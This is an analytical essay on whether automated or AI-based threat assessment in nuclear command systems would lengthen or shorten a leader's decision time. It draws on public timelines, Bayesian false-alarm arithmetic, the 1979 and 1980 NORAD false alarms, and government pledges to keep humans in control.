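# Would automated threat assessment give leaders more or less time to decide on nuclear use?

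## What happens between a missile launch and a leader's decision?

Automated threat assessment is software, which may include machine learning, that uses data from warning sensors to judge whether an attack is under way and what kind it is. It would be part of the system that connects a national leader to nuclear weapons. The American system, called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), consists of the satellites, radars, command posts, radio links, procedures and people through which a president learns of an attack and can order a response. Some analysts expect faster assessment to give leaders more minutes to think. Others expect those extra minutes to be lost because states would adopt quicker launch procedures, rivals would speed up as well, or leaders would rely too heavily on the software.

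Most public information about this process concerns the United States. Even there, the exact procedures are secret, and the published timings come from outside analysts, former officers and unclassified government studies.

### From detection to the order

Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, reconstructed the warning sequence partly from interviews with C. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once headed US Strategic Command (the military command responsible for nuclear forces), and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and pass it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command,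 Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, are less precise about the satellites, saying they detect a launch within minutes of liftoff. The five American ground-based warning radars have a range of about 3,000 miles, so an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) enters their view roughly ten minutes into its flight, depending on where it was launched.

Officers then have to work out the origin, size, type and likely targets of the reported attack, a step called attack characterization. US practice is to require evidence from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, such as infrared satellites and radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* calls this rule "dual phenomenology". *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a congressionally required study by the Institute for Defense Analyses,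 describes two further checks against false alarms. Human analysts weigh the data against the international situation, and a conference of officers compares independent sources.

Warning crews must give a preliminary verdict on whether North America is under attack within three minutes of the first sensor reports, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018). Blair, a Princeton researcher, had once been an ICBM launch officer. If the first report comes from a satellite, the three minutes can run out before any radar could have seen an intercontinental missile. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under severe time pressure might therefore order a launch before the ground radars have added their evidence.

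Next, officers have to reach the president. Kehler described a graduated process in which they first consult advisers and then bring in more and more senior people. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably connect the president immediately. According to Blair, key advisers have failed to join emergency conferences in time, both in exercises and after real missile launches by North Korea and other countries, and on some occasions the president and the head of Strategic Command were the only people on the call. The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options. Blair reported that this briefing may last as little as 30 seconds in some high-threat situations. Aides may be moving the president to a bunker or an aircraft at the same time, and secure communications are less reliable on the move.

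The president alone makes the decision. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff takes part in the conference that authenticates the order but is not in the chain of command for it, as a chairman told Congress in 2021 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The president can choose from strike options that planners have prepared in advance, which a military aide carries in a briefcase called the "football", or order nothing and wait. Planners can put together a small new option fairly quickly, but a large one for new objectives would take longer than a missile's flight.

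If the president orders a strike, they confirm their identity with a code card, and the Pentagon command center converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. Knight-Boyle estimates that this step takes one minute, while Blair estimates a couple of minutes. Underground missile crews then need a little over a minute to complete their checklist. Blair estimates that as many as 400 ICBMs could leave their silos within five minutes of the order, while submarines would need about 15 minutes.

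### The time budget

These steps fit into a simple sum:

D = F − (d + a + c + x)

F is the time from launch to first impact, d the time to detect the launch, a the time to assess it, c the time to convene and brief the people needed for the decision, and x the time to send and carry out an order. Subtracting d, a, c and x from F leaves the decision time, D, which is how long a leader can deliberate after the briefing before an order would come too late. Physics and geography largely determine the flight times and the radar delay. The other figures are public estimates that outsiders cannot check against the classified procedures.

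An undated article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, gives a second set of figures for x: two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles.

| Term | Public estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| F, flight | 30 minutes from another continent; 15 from a submarine near the coast | Blair |
| d, detection | Near-instant to a few minutes by satellite; about 10 minutes by radar | Knight-Boyle; Cortino and Murphy |
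| a, assessment | Preliminary verdict within 3 minutes of first reports | Blair |
| c, convening and briefing | Briefing as short as 30 seconds; no figure for gathering people | Blair |
| x, execution | 2 to 5 minutes for ICBMs; 12 to 15 for submarines | Nuclear Threat Initiative; Blair; Knight-Boyle |

If an ICBM takes 30 minutes to arrive, and satellite detection takes one minute, assessment three, the briefing half a minute and launching the American missiles five, then D, the time left to decide, is 30 − 9.5, or about 20 minutes. If the officers wait for radar before they start the three-minute assessment, D drops to between 11 and 12 minutes. For a missile from a nearby submarine, with satellite detection only, D is between five and six minutes.

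Experts' estimates of D are mostly lower. Blair wrote of six minutes or less in some high-threat situations, which is close to the submarine case. For a salvo of 100 Russian ICBMs, The Japan Times (2017) reported his estimate as ten minutes at most. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, leaves the president two to three minutes out of thirty, at best. The radar-confirmed sum would fall to that figure if about nine more minutes went to confirming the warning, gathering people or keeping a margin for the launch, which is possible. Blair estimates the length of the briefing but not the time needed to find a sleeping president and the right advisers, and c is probably the least certain number in the budget.

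How much automation would help depends on which estimate is right. Saving one minute in assessment would add a tenth to a ten-minute window, but a third or a half to Lewis's window of three or two minutes.

The times for each step can't simply be added up, because the steps can overlap. Officers can convene a conference while analysts are still at work. Chambers and colleagues reject the idea of a linear sequence altogether. They describe leaders going back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, more often when there is less time pressure. A minute saved in one step therefore does not always give the leader another minute to decide.

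Flight time (F) also depends on what the attacker is aiming at. A submarine-launched missile fired at Washington might land in 15 minutes, while the silos in the northern plains still had longer. Existing warning sensors are poorly placed to spot cruise missiles and manoeuvring hypersonic gliders, so most of their flight could be over before there was anything to assess.

Assessment software mainly affects how long it takes to assess a possible attack. It cannot change the missile's flight time. Chambers and colleagues judged that in a large missile attack, even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes. In the slides *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Stanford researcher Lin (2025) likewise says AI would bring marginal benefits to attack warning because physics constrains it.

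### When the deadline binds

Warning can be tactical or strategic. Tactical warning is evidence that an attack has already been launched, and the time budget starts when it arrives. Strategic warning is evidence, hours to months ahead, that an opponent is preparing to attack.

A state that receives tactical warning can respond in two basic ways. It can launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the attacker's warheads explode. According to a collection of documents at the National Security Archive, White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner observed as early as 1959 that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch could give the United States time to fire its missiles before it lost them. The alternative is ride-out, which means absorbing the attack and deciding afterwards. Ride-out makes sense only for a state with a second-strike capability, meaning forces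 that can retaliate after a first strike.

D is a hard limit only for a state that wants to launch before impact. If a leader has resolved to ride out any attack and has submarines at sea that the enemy cannot find, the leader, or a successor, still has those submarines an hour after D reaches zero and can spend that hour finding out what exploded and where. The time budget describes the deadline for saving weapons that would otherwise be lost. In the American case, those are mostly ICBMs, because their silos cannot move, while bombers can take off given enough notice and submarines on patrol are already hidden.

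Researchers disagree about how far the deadline binds American presidents. Chambers and colleagues argue that it rarely would, because a president can always decline to fire and keep gathering information. If an attack threatened only a few ICBMs, hundreds would remain along with the submarines, and there would be little reason to hurry. Pressure would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to disarm the country, which they consider extremely unlikely. They add that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning, though all have kept the option. They also think the United States is most likely to use nuclear weapons in response to an opponent's nuclear strike in a regional war, where the president would have hours or days to decide and the formula would hardly apply.

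Blair argued that the same system's procedures hurry the president toward launching, a pressure he called "jamming". Officers work from checklists and rehearse a script that ends in a quick authorisation. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that planners never accepted "at the operational level" the policy of absorbing the first wave.

The two accounts are closer than they look, because Chambers and colleagues describe what policy and the mix of forces permit, while Blair describes what drills and deadlines encourage. Both also argued for a policy. The institute's study recommended keeping the ability to launch promptly, and Blair, who co-founded the Global Zero campaign, wanted to abolish launch on warning. But both treat fear for the command system as a reason to decide quickly, separate from the threat to the silos. A president who expects to be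 dead or cut off in ten minutes faces a deadline even if every submarine is safe.

### What software could take over, and what it does now

Nuclear command systems already use computers throughout, so automation is a matter of degree. The most modest form is sensor fusion, which merges satellite and radar data into a single picture so that one missile does not appear as two. Software could also classify the missiles, estimate their number and predict where they will land. Existing radars already supply data for estimating launch and impact points. A more heavily automated system could estimate the probability that the attack is real, drawing on intelligence reports and the state of relations with the suspected attacker, as human analysts do now. The most automated system could draft response options and recommend one.

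Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, expects the later steps on this path to attract more interest than automated launch. Ford, who ran arms control policy at the State Department in 2020, argues that a president with only a few minutes can currently do little more than pick from a short menu of options. A good decision-support tool might let the president ask to spare certain targets and immediately see what difference that would make. This would leave every term in the budget unchanged, including F, but improve what a leader could do with D.

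Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, offers a way to rank such uses by risk. An application is less risky if, among other things, its mistakes do little harm, humans have time to review its output, and someone can check that output against a known truth. Lin's later slides include a rough scorecard based on these criteria. "Situation monitoring", the function that includes warning, scores well on time for human review and fairly well on checkable answers, though the stakes are high. Decision-making fails nearly every test. The good score for review time fits the daily work of watching an opponent's forces much better than it fits the three minutes after a launch, when a human has the least time to examine the basis for the output.

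Lin says that no public information shows how any specific nation uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control. The closest example he cites is a non-nuclear one, an AI-enabled detection system that the Defense Department announced in 2023 for watching the airspace over Washington. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues reported that the US Air Force was developing a tool to display crisis information to the president. They described it as a visual aid and did not mention machine learning.

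In the most recent assessment, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp say that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. Some work continues, such as on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but the department is concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. American forces have already used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran. Governments classify warning software, so the lack of public reports of AI in these systems is weak evidence that it isn't there.

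The hardware around such software is changing in any case. The January update of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes an architecture of perhaps 250 systems, many of which the Defense Department is replacing. Cortino and Murphy list new infrared warning satellites among the replacements, with two for the polar region due to launch in 2028. New sensors need new processing, so engineers may make decisions about automation as ordinary design choices long before any leader debates them as nuclear policy.

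Russia may have a system that automates much more than threat assessment. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, apparently to launch the remaining arsenal if sensors confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the General Staff was lost. Ford believes it is still in service. Perimeter acts after impact, so it fits a policy of riding out an attack before retaliating. If it works as Ford describes, it gives a Russian leader less reason to rush, because retaliation would not depend on that leader surviving.

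### Promises of human control

Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of decisions about nuclear use, and Lin collects the main texts. The United States said in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain promised that year to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. France joined Britain and the United States in a 2022 paper with wording close to the American promise. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*.

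These are political statements. Cortino and Murphy point out that no legal framework requires nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop. Ford calls the Biden–Xi agreement "low-hanging fruit" because few leaders would want to hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Lin observes that "the loop" in which humans are to be kept plainly includes the decision to launch, but that nobody has settled whether it includes the assessment of early-warning data. The texts on human control differ on this point. The American and French versions cover "informing" the decision, which can be read to include attack assessment, while the Biden–Xi statement mentions only the decision. The US Congress, in a defence act for fiscal year 2025 quoted by the Arms Control Association, refers to human action in the "execution" of the president's decisions, which comes after assessment.

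Even the broader wording may not require much. Lin imagines a chain with no humans in it, from the satellites and radars to a high-confidence recommendation on the president's screen. The president then makes the decision and so counts as a human in the loop, but has only the information the machine has supplied, and people already tend to defer to computers. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least raise the question of what the human is supposed to do. No government has yet said what such control would require of the officers who now have three minutes to decide whether an attack is real.

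## How could faster assessment give leaders more time?

If software helped the officers reach a verdict in one minute instead of three, the president might have two more minutes to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Horowitz (2026) writes that if software spotted a launch sooner, it could "buy back time" for a leader to weigh a response. Horowitz uses the phrase because militaries already worry that faster missiles are shortening the time between launch and impact.

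Four things have to be true for this to work:

1. Assessment takes up a meaningful share of the available time.
2. Software can shorten it without making it less accurate.
3. The minutes saved reach the leader.
4. The leader uses them to think.

An example with invented numbers shows how much time advocates might hope to save. A missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Detecting it takes two minutes, assessing the attack takes five, convening and briefing take five, and sending and carrying out an order take eight, which leaves the leader 10 minutes to decide. If software cuts the assessment to two minutes and nothing else changes, the leader has 13 minutes. If the opponent then fields a missile that arrives three minutes sooner, the leader has 10 again.

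### What the advocates claim

Most people who favour AI in nuclear command make a weaker or different claim. Hays (2026), a former space policy adviser at the Pentagon, comes closest to Horowitz. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays writes that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and more certain, which would leave time for "more robust and longer conferencing among more decision makers". Officers would spend less of their conference working out whether the attack is real because the assessment would be clearer, whereas Horowitz expects it to be faster.

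Hays is also wary of the technology. A table in the study places automated threat assessment in the highest risk category if it relies on opaque or unverified models and shortens the time humans have to decide. Launching without human authorisation is in the same category. Hays's first recommendation is to put resilience and redundancy ahead of speed.

US Strategic Command talks more readily about speed, but mostly in other parts of its work. In his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* that October, General Anthony Cotton, then its head, said the command was developing AI tools to help leaders respond to "complex, time-sensitive scenarios". He said advanced systems could inform leaders faster, but a human would always make the decision. Three weeks later, at an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, he gave the example of a president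 asking for a particular course of action. Cotton would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours, according to the transcript, *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024). He also wanted quicker analysis of intelligence and quicker reports on the state of his forces.

That saves planning time after the president has started to consider a response. In a regional war it could save hours. During a missile attack it wouldn't extend the president's deadline, though it might provide an option that planners could not otherwise have finished in time.

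Cotton's purpose also differs from Horowitz's. In 2025 he told the Senate, in testimony that Hays quotes, that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In a 2024 speech he called for "faster and better decisions" to keep an advantage over adversaries. A commander with that aim might use a saved minute to act sooner, while Horowitz's argument depends on the president using it to deliberate.

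Other advocates mainly expect AI to make warning more accurate. Reiner and Wehsener (2019) say in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* that it could catch false alarms and missed attacks and process data more efficiently. Scharre and Depp argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), an article republished by the Center for a New American Security, that AI could lower nuclear risk by improving early warning, provided that people do not surrender their judgement to it.

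Reiner and Wehsener were replying to Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who shared Horowitz's worry. Lowther and McGiffin argued that Russian and Chinese nuclear modernisation was rapidly reducing American leaders' decision time, and concluded that the United States should build an automated system to respond to an attack. Reiner and Wehsener did not think the problem called for removing humans from launch decisions. Shrinking flight times are therefore not by themselves an argument for giving a leader more time to think, because some people conclude from them that the response should be automated instead.

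### How much time is there to save?

If assessment takes three minutes, as Blair reported, even instant software can save no more than three.

But Blair's figure covers only the preliminary verdict, and officers keep assessing the attack afterward. Hays describes a series of conferences, with early ones to weigh the warning data, later ones to confirm the details of the launch and coordinate a response, and the last ones to oversee the order. So some assessment happens during the time that the formula counts as convening and briefing. Better software might shorten that assessment too, but outsiders do not know how long it lasts.

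How much time faster assessment could save also depends on how the minutes are spent now. Hays points out that American warning systems have relied on automation from the beginning. In the 1950s the SAGE air defence network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors. The first ballistic missile warning radars filtered cluttered returns automatically, and by the 1970s satellites could pick out the heat of a missile from the background without a human looking at each signal. Since machines already do these calculations, people probably spend much of the remaining time comparing sources, asking whether an attack makes sense in the circumstances, and agreeing on an answer.

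New software could save time by answering questions that officers now settle by talking to each other, or by making them willing to talk less. Talking less would remove a check, so whether the time saved is worthwhile depends on how useful that check was.

Today's three-minute assessment may also be the wrong baseline for judging how much time software saves. The United States is adding warning satellites in several different orbits, which will produce much more data of uneven quality. Hays asks how officers should weigh reports from newer sensors that have not gone through nuclear certification, the formal process of showing that a system will do exactly what its designers intended. Cotton complained at the CSIS event of terabytes of data that would otherwise "hit the floor" because his staff could not process them. Without better software, officers might need more than three minutes to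 assess the data, or might have to ignore most of it. Software that kept the assessment at three minutes would then save time, although leaders would have no more time than they do now.

### Can software shorten the assessment?

Automated assessment should save more time when sensors conflict than when they agree, because agreement leaves officers little to sort out. If a satellite reported a heat source that no radar could find, for instance, officers would have to decide whether it was a missile. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, accepts that AI could help resolve such conflicts faster. According to Hays, engineers are exploring AI that helps distinguish real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight, and the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. This work shows interest in the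 technology, but not how many minutes it would save in a warning centre, and the time saved would be useful only if the assessments were correct.

Accurate software saves no time if officers do not trust it. Horowitz calls this a "trust gap", a period in which a technology works better than its users think. Distrustful officers would repeat the software's work by hand, so the assessment would take as long as before, or longer, since they would have one more result to reconcile. Horowitz adds that a trust gap could lead officers to keep treating a warning as real after the software had correctly identified it as false. Officers who accepted every result at once would save the most time but catch none of the software's mistakes. The time saved is justified only to the extent that officers have good reason to check less.

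Good reasons may be hard to find when many programs feed into one another. Reiner and Wehsener used public sources to identify 99 of the 200 or more American nuclear command systems. After interviewing specialists, they judged that about 39 percent of these were plausible candidates for deep learning, the type of AI that learns from data through many-layered networks. They also asked how errors would compound as information moved up through a series of such systems. If ten programs each give the right output 99 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and the final result needs all ten to be right, then that result is right only about 90 percent of the time. An officer who doubts it has to find out which of the ten went wrong, which could easily take up the minutes the programs saved.

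Software cannot shorten the wait for a second sensor, because the missile still has to fly into the radars' view. During the wait, software could finish all the work that depends on satellite data, leaving officers only the comparison with the radar track. Better networks might help a little more. Hays describes plans to link American and allied radars, including those on warships, with AI handing over the tracking of a missile from one radar to another. A radar nearer the launch site would detect the missile sooner, but the time gained would come mainly from the radar's location, and officers would still have to decide whether it was reliable enough to count as the second source.

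A quicker but worse way to save this time is to decide without waiting for radar. If software can report after four minutes that an attack is almost certain, a president with a deadline may see little point in waiting. Hays warns that automated acceleration could bypass the sensors officers need to corroborate a first report. The president would nominally gain several minutes but give up the rule that protects against a fault in one type of sensor.

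### Do the minutes reach the leader?

The saving in the invented example depends on each step waiting for the one before it. In practice, officers start gathering people while analysts are still working, which changes the result a great deal. The table uses the same figures but splits the five minutes of convening and briefing into four minutes to gather people and one to brief them. It shows how much decision time the leader has under different arrangements.

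| Arrangement (invented figures) | Minutes to decide, five-minute assessment | Minutes to decide, two-minute assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Each step waits for the one before | 10 | 13 |
| Officers gather people during the assessment, in four minutes | 14 | 15 |
| Officers gather people during the assessment, in six minutes | 13 | 13 |
| Officers wait for radar before gathering anyone | 6 | 6 |

In the second row, the software finishes three minutes earlier, but two of those minutes are spent waiting for people to join the call. In the third row, all three are spent waiting. The last row covers a case in which radar first detects the missile at minute ten and officers need another minute to compare the radar and satellite data, so reading the satellite data faster makes no difference.

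The officers in that last row could give the leader ten minutes instead of six, with no new software, if they gathered people while they waited for the radar. The American system already works partly this way, and Kehler described officers bringing in more senior people as the evidence builds. Gathering people early leaves less time for software to save, and it makes the time needed to find the president and the advisers one of the most important unknowns in the argument.

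Software might still help indirectly. To avoid waking a president for every odd signal, commanders have a reason to wait for more evidence before they call. If software identified the harmless signals earlier, commanders could call sooner about the rest.

The officers between the assessment and the president may also use the saved minutes themselves. Hays wants more decision makers in the conference, and gathering them takes time. If the assessment finishes three minutes early and the officers spend two of those minutes getting the defence secretary on the line, the president gains only one minute but has someone to consult. That may be better than giving the president all three minutes alone, since Blair describes advisers who failed to join emergency conferences in time.

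Faster assessment gives leaders more time only if someone plans for it in advance. Each conference follows a structured script, according to Hays, so an early verdict helps the president only if the script lets the briefing start early too. The president's deadline must also stay the same. If the military adopts a launch procedure that relies on the faster verdict, or a rival shortens its own attack, the time gained could be lost before any crisis begins.

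### Would a leader use the time to think?

Horowitz bases this part of the argument on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement (System 1) and slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). Time pressure pushes people towards intuitive judgement. If faster detection relieved some of that pressure, a leader could reason more deliberately and would be less likely to launch hastily in response to a false warning.

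Faster assessment could plausibly give leaders more time, but the size of the effect is unknown. A president with 13 minutes instead of 10 to decide on nuclear war would still be under enormous pressure, and the theory does not imply that three extra minutes would change how a person reasons. Horowitz acknowledges that researchers do not yet have the evidence to settle how AI affects nuclear stability, because states are at an early stage of adopting it.

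The timing of the extra minutes matters too. In the invented example, the order has to go out by minute 22 regardless of the software. The president starts deliberating at minute 12 with the slower assessment and at minute 9 with the faster one. The three extra minutes therefore come at the beginning, when the evidence is thinnest and the radars have barely detected the missile, if at all.

An earlier start is still useful because it gives the president time to ask questions, hear from more than one adviser and wait for the radar data. But the extra time helps only if the president has a source of information other than the software. Lin's imaginary president has a confident recommendation on a screen and nothing to compare it with, so 13 minutes might be no more useful than ten.

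Briefing the president earlier can even do harm. If software wrongly classified a false alarm as an attack at minute four, the president would be drawn into a crisis. With a slower assessment, officers might have found the error at minute eight, before anybody briefed the president.

### Making better use of the same minutes

Software could help most in a false alarm by ending it early, so that the president has nothing to decide. In November 1979 a training tape in a warning computer made it look as if the Soviet Union was attacking. Officers held a threat assessment conference, but Hays notes that it never escalated to a missile attack conference. Software that recognised the mistake sooner would have shortened the alarm, but Lin doubts that software would have done so. A realistic tape contains the sensor data of a real attack, so somebody has to look beyond the sensors to detect the mistake.

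A clearer briefing could help the president make better use of the ten minutes available for a decision. Hays suggests replacing a yes-or-no choice with screens that show the consequences of different courses of action, so that civilian leaders can consider diplomatic or non-nuclear responses. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, thinks machine learning could also reduce human error and bias in a crisis, but warns that its own limitations could raise the risk of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". A badly designed briefing would probably fail this way, since a president with ten minutes to decide is unlikely to notice what the screen has left out.

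Other proposals would predict the enemy's next move. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Peters, 2026), proposes that the Pentagon use AI models of an adversary's decision-making. Peters imagines asking how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model might estimate a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the result as one input among several. Peters does not want AI to speed up the decision itself. Like the retired general John Shanahan, Peters expects the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions to outweigh the benefits.

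*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, is more sceptical of such forecasts. It argues that AI's value lies in mapping the many ways a crisis could develop, and suggests that staffs could examine millions of scenarios instead of the current handful.

Staffs could do most of this work before a crisis or during a slow one, when they have time to question the output. It is much less suited to the minutes after a launch. A president can read "10 percent" in a second, but deciding how far to trust that number could take longer than the missile's flight, because there is no record of past nuclear exchanges to check it against.

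## Can a machine tell a real attack from a false alarm?

Officers have to recheck software they cannot trust, so the time it saves depends on how often it is wrong. It can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening, and the harm from each mistake depends on what the leader plans to do. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) therefore argued in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* that the choice of launch policy depends partly on how reliable the warning is. A false alarm is tolerable if the leader intends to ride out any attack, but it could start a nuclear war if the leader intends to launch on warning.

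### The same alarm in calm and in crisis

If attacks are rare enough, most alarms from even a very accurate detector will be false. Suppose that software catches 99.9 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 harmless cases, where a case is anything the sensors pick up that somebody has to judge. Suppose also that in calm times one case in a million is an attack. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

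If ten out of ten million cases are attacks, the software catches practically all of them but also gives about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms are real. In a crisis, the chance that a case is an attack might rise to one in a thousand. The software would then catch 9,990 of the 10,000 attacks in ten million cases and still give about 1,000 false alarms, so about 91 percent of its alarms would be real.

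The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(attack | alarm) = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the chance of an attack before the alarm, h is the share of attacks the software catches, and f is the share of harmless cases that set it off. The software is the same in both examples, but its alarm is almost certainly false in calm times and probably correct in the crisis. Even in the crisis, a president who launched would have about one chance in eleven of retaliating against an attack that never happened.

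Someone has to estimate p, the probability of an attack before the alarm is taken into account. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of warning signals, cautions that such estimates may be "fuzzy" because they may rest on little evidence. The uncertainty matters because if the chance in calm times were one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the same alarm would have a 9 percent chance of being real instead of 1 percent.

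American officers have made a rougher version of this adjustment. *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account of the rule at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). The rule gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so a single sensor could be enough. NORAD was even prepared to count the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs or jamming might have caused it.

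Bayes' rule supports taking an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but only if the false-alarm rate stays the same. That rate might rise because both sides would be moving forces and perhaps jamming each other's sensors. If false alarms became ten times as common, the 91 percent would fall to 50. Officers could also count the crisis twice. If the software had already used intelligence reports to arrive at 91 percent, an officer who raised that figure because of the crisis would be using the same evidence again.

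Real warning centres judge many cases. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported to the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* that officers held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. If each conference counts as a case, software with the invented error rate would give a false alarm about once every six years at the 1979 pace, and about once every two years at the busier pace of early 1980.

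### When two sensors share a fault

A second sensor can make a rare event believable. The table continues the example with two detectors of equal accuracy.

| Evidence (invented figures) | Chance of a real attack, calm | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 91% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Two alarms, one in 100 false alarms shared | About 50% | 99.9% |
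| Two alarms, all false alarms shared | 1% | 91% |

The American rule of waiting for both satellites and radar assumes the case in the second row. In the third row, one in every hundred of the first detector's false alarms comes from a fault that also sets off the second, which cuts the calm-time figure from 99 percent to about 50. In a 1987 analysis summarised by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), Carter argued, without giving numbers, that redundant sensors are very unlikely to give false reports at the same moment unless they share a way of failing.

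On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software had somehow passed its simulated attack to the live display, and NORAD could never reproduce the failure. Most accounts instead blame a training tape.

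Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have judged the attack real. Lin thinks only someone who looked beyond the sensors could have recognised the mistake.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the 1979 NORAD false alarm to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). A simulated attack had entered NORAD's computer system, but the sensors were still reporting normally, and some also sent data straight to other command posts. In less than a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. The satellites were working and showed no launches to match the display, and the radars detected no missiles coming from submarines.

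Whether an AI would have been fooled in 1979 depends on where it got its data. If it had read the satellites and radars directly, one input would have shown 200 missiles and the others none. If it had read only NORAD's processed picture, it would probably have been fooled, as NORAD's own staff were at first. Lin would be right about a simulation that replaced the data at every sensor, but that did not happen in 1979. The officers could find the mistake from the sensors alone, although it helped that relations with Moscow were calm enough to make people sceptical from the start, as Wright (2015) recalls in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

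An AI that detected the conflicting data could still have wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had blinded the satellites, especially if the AI's designers had copied NORAD's crisis rule about lost sensors. To avoid this error, it would have needed reliable information about whether each sensor was working.

The officers took longer to reach a conclusion than to spot the problem. Brown put the whole assessment at under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that there was no attack. If a missile came from a nearby submarine and the other steps took as long as assumed earlier, a president would have two and a half minutes to decide after a six-minute assessment, or half a minute after an eight-minute one.

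### A fault after the assessment

The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m., when a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but bomber crews still ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After that, the Pentagon's screen showed an attack too.

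According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers disbelieved the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD tested the lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff had no screen showing what they were sending, so they could not see the mistake.

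Better assessment software would not have prevented this alarm, because NORAD's computers had correctly found no attack and the chip garbled the outgoing messages. Engineers then added ordinary error checks to the messages, changed the format of the test messages and gave NORAD a display of its outgoing warnings. Strategic Air Command also told its duty officer to compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data under most conditions, instead of alerting the bombers at any sign of attack.

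Software that merges all the data into one picture could make such faults harder to notice. In 1980, officers at the command posts became suspicious partly because their screens disagreed. If every post had received the same merged picture, a mistake in it would have looked the same everywhere. The Pentagon could keep that check by showing the raw sensor feeds beside the merged picture, but officers would then need time to look at both.

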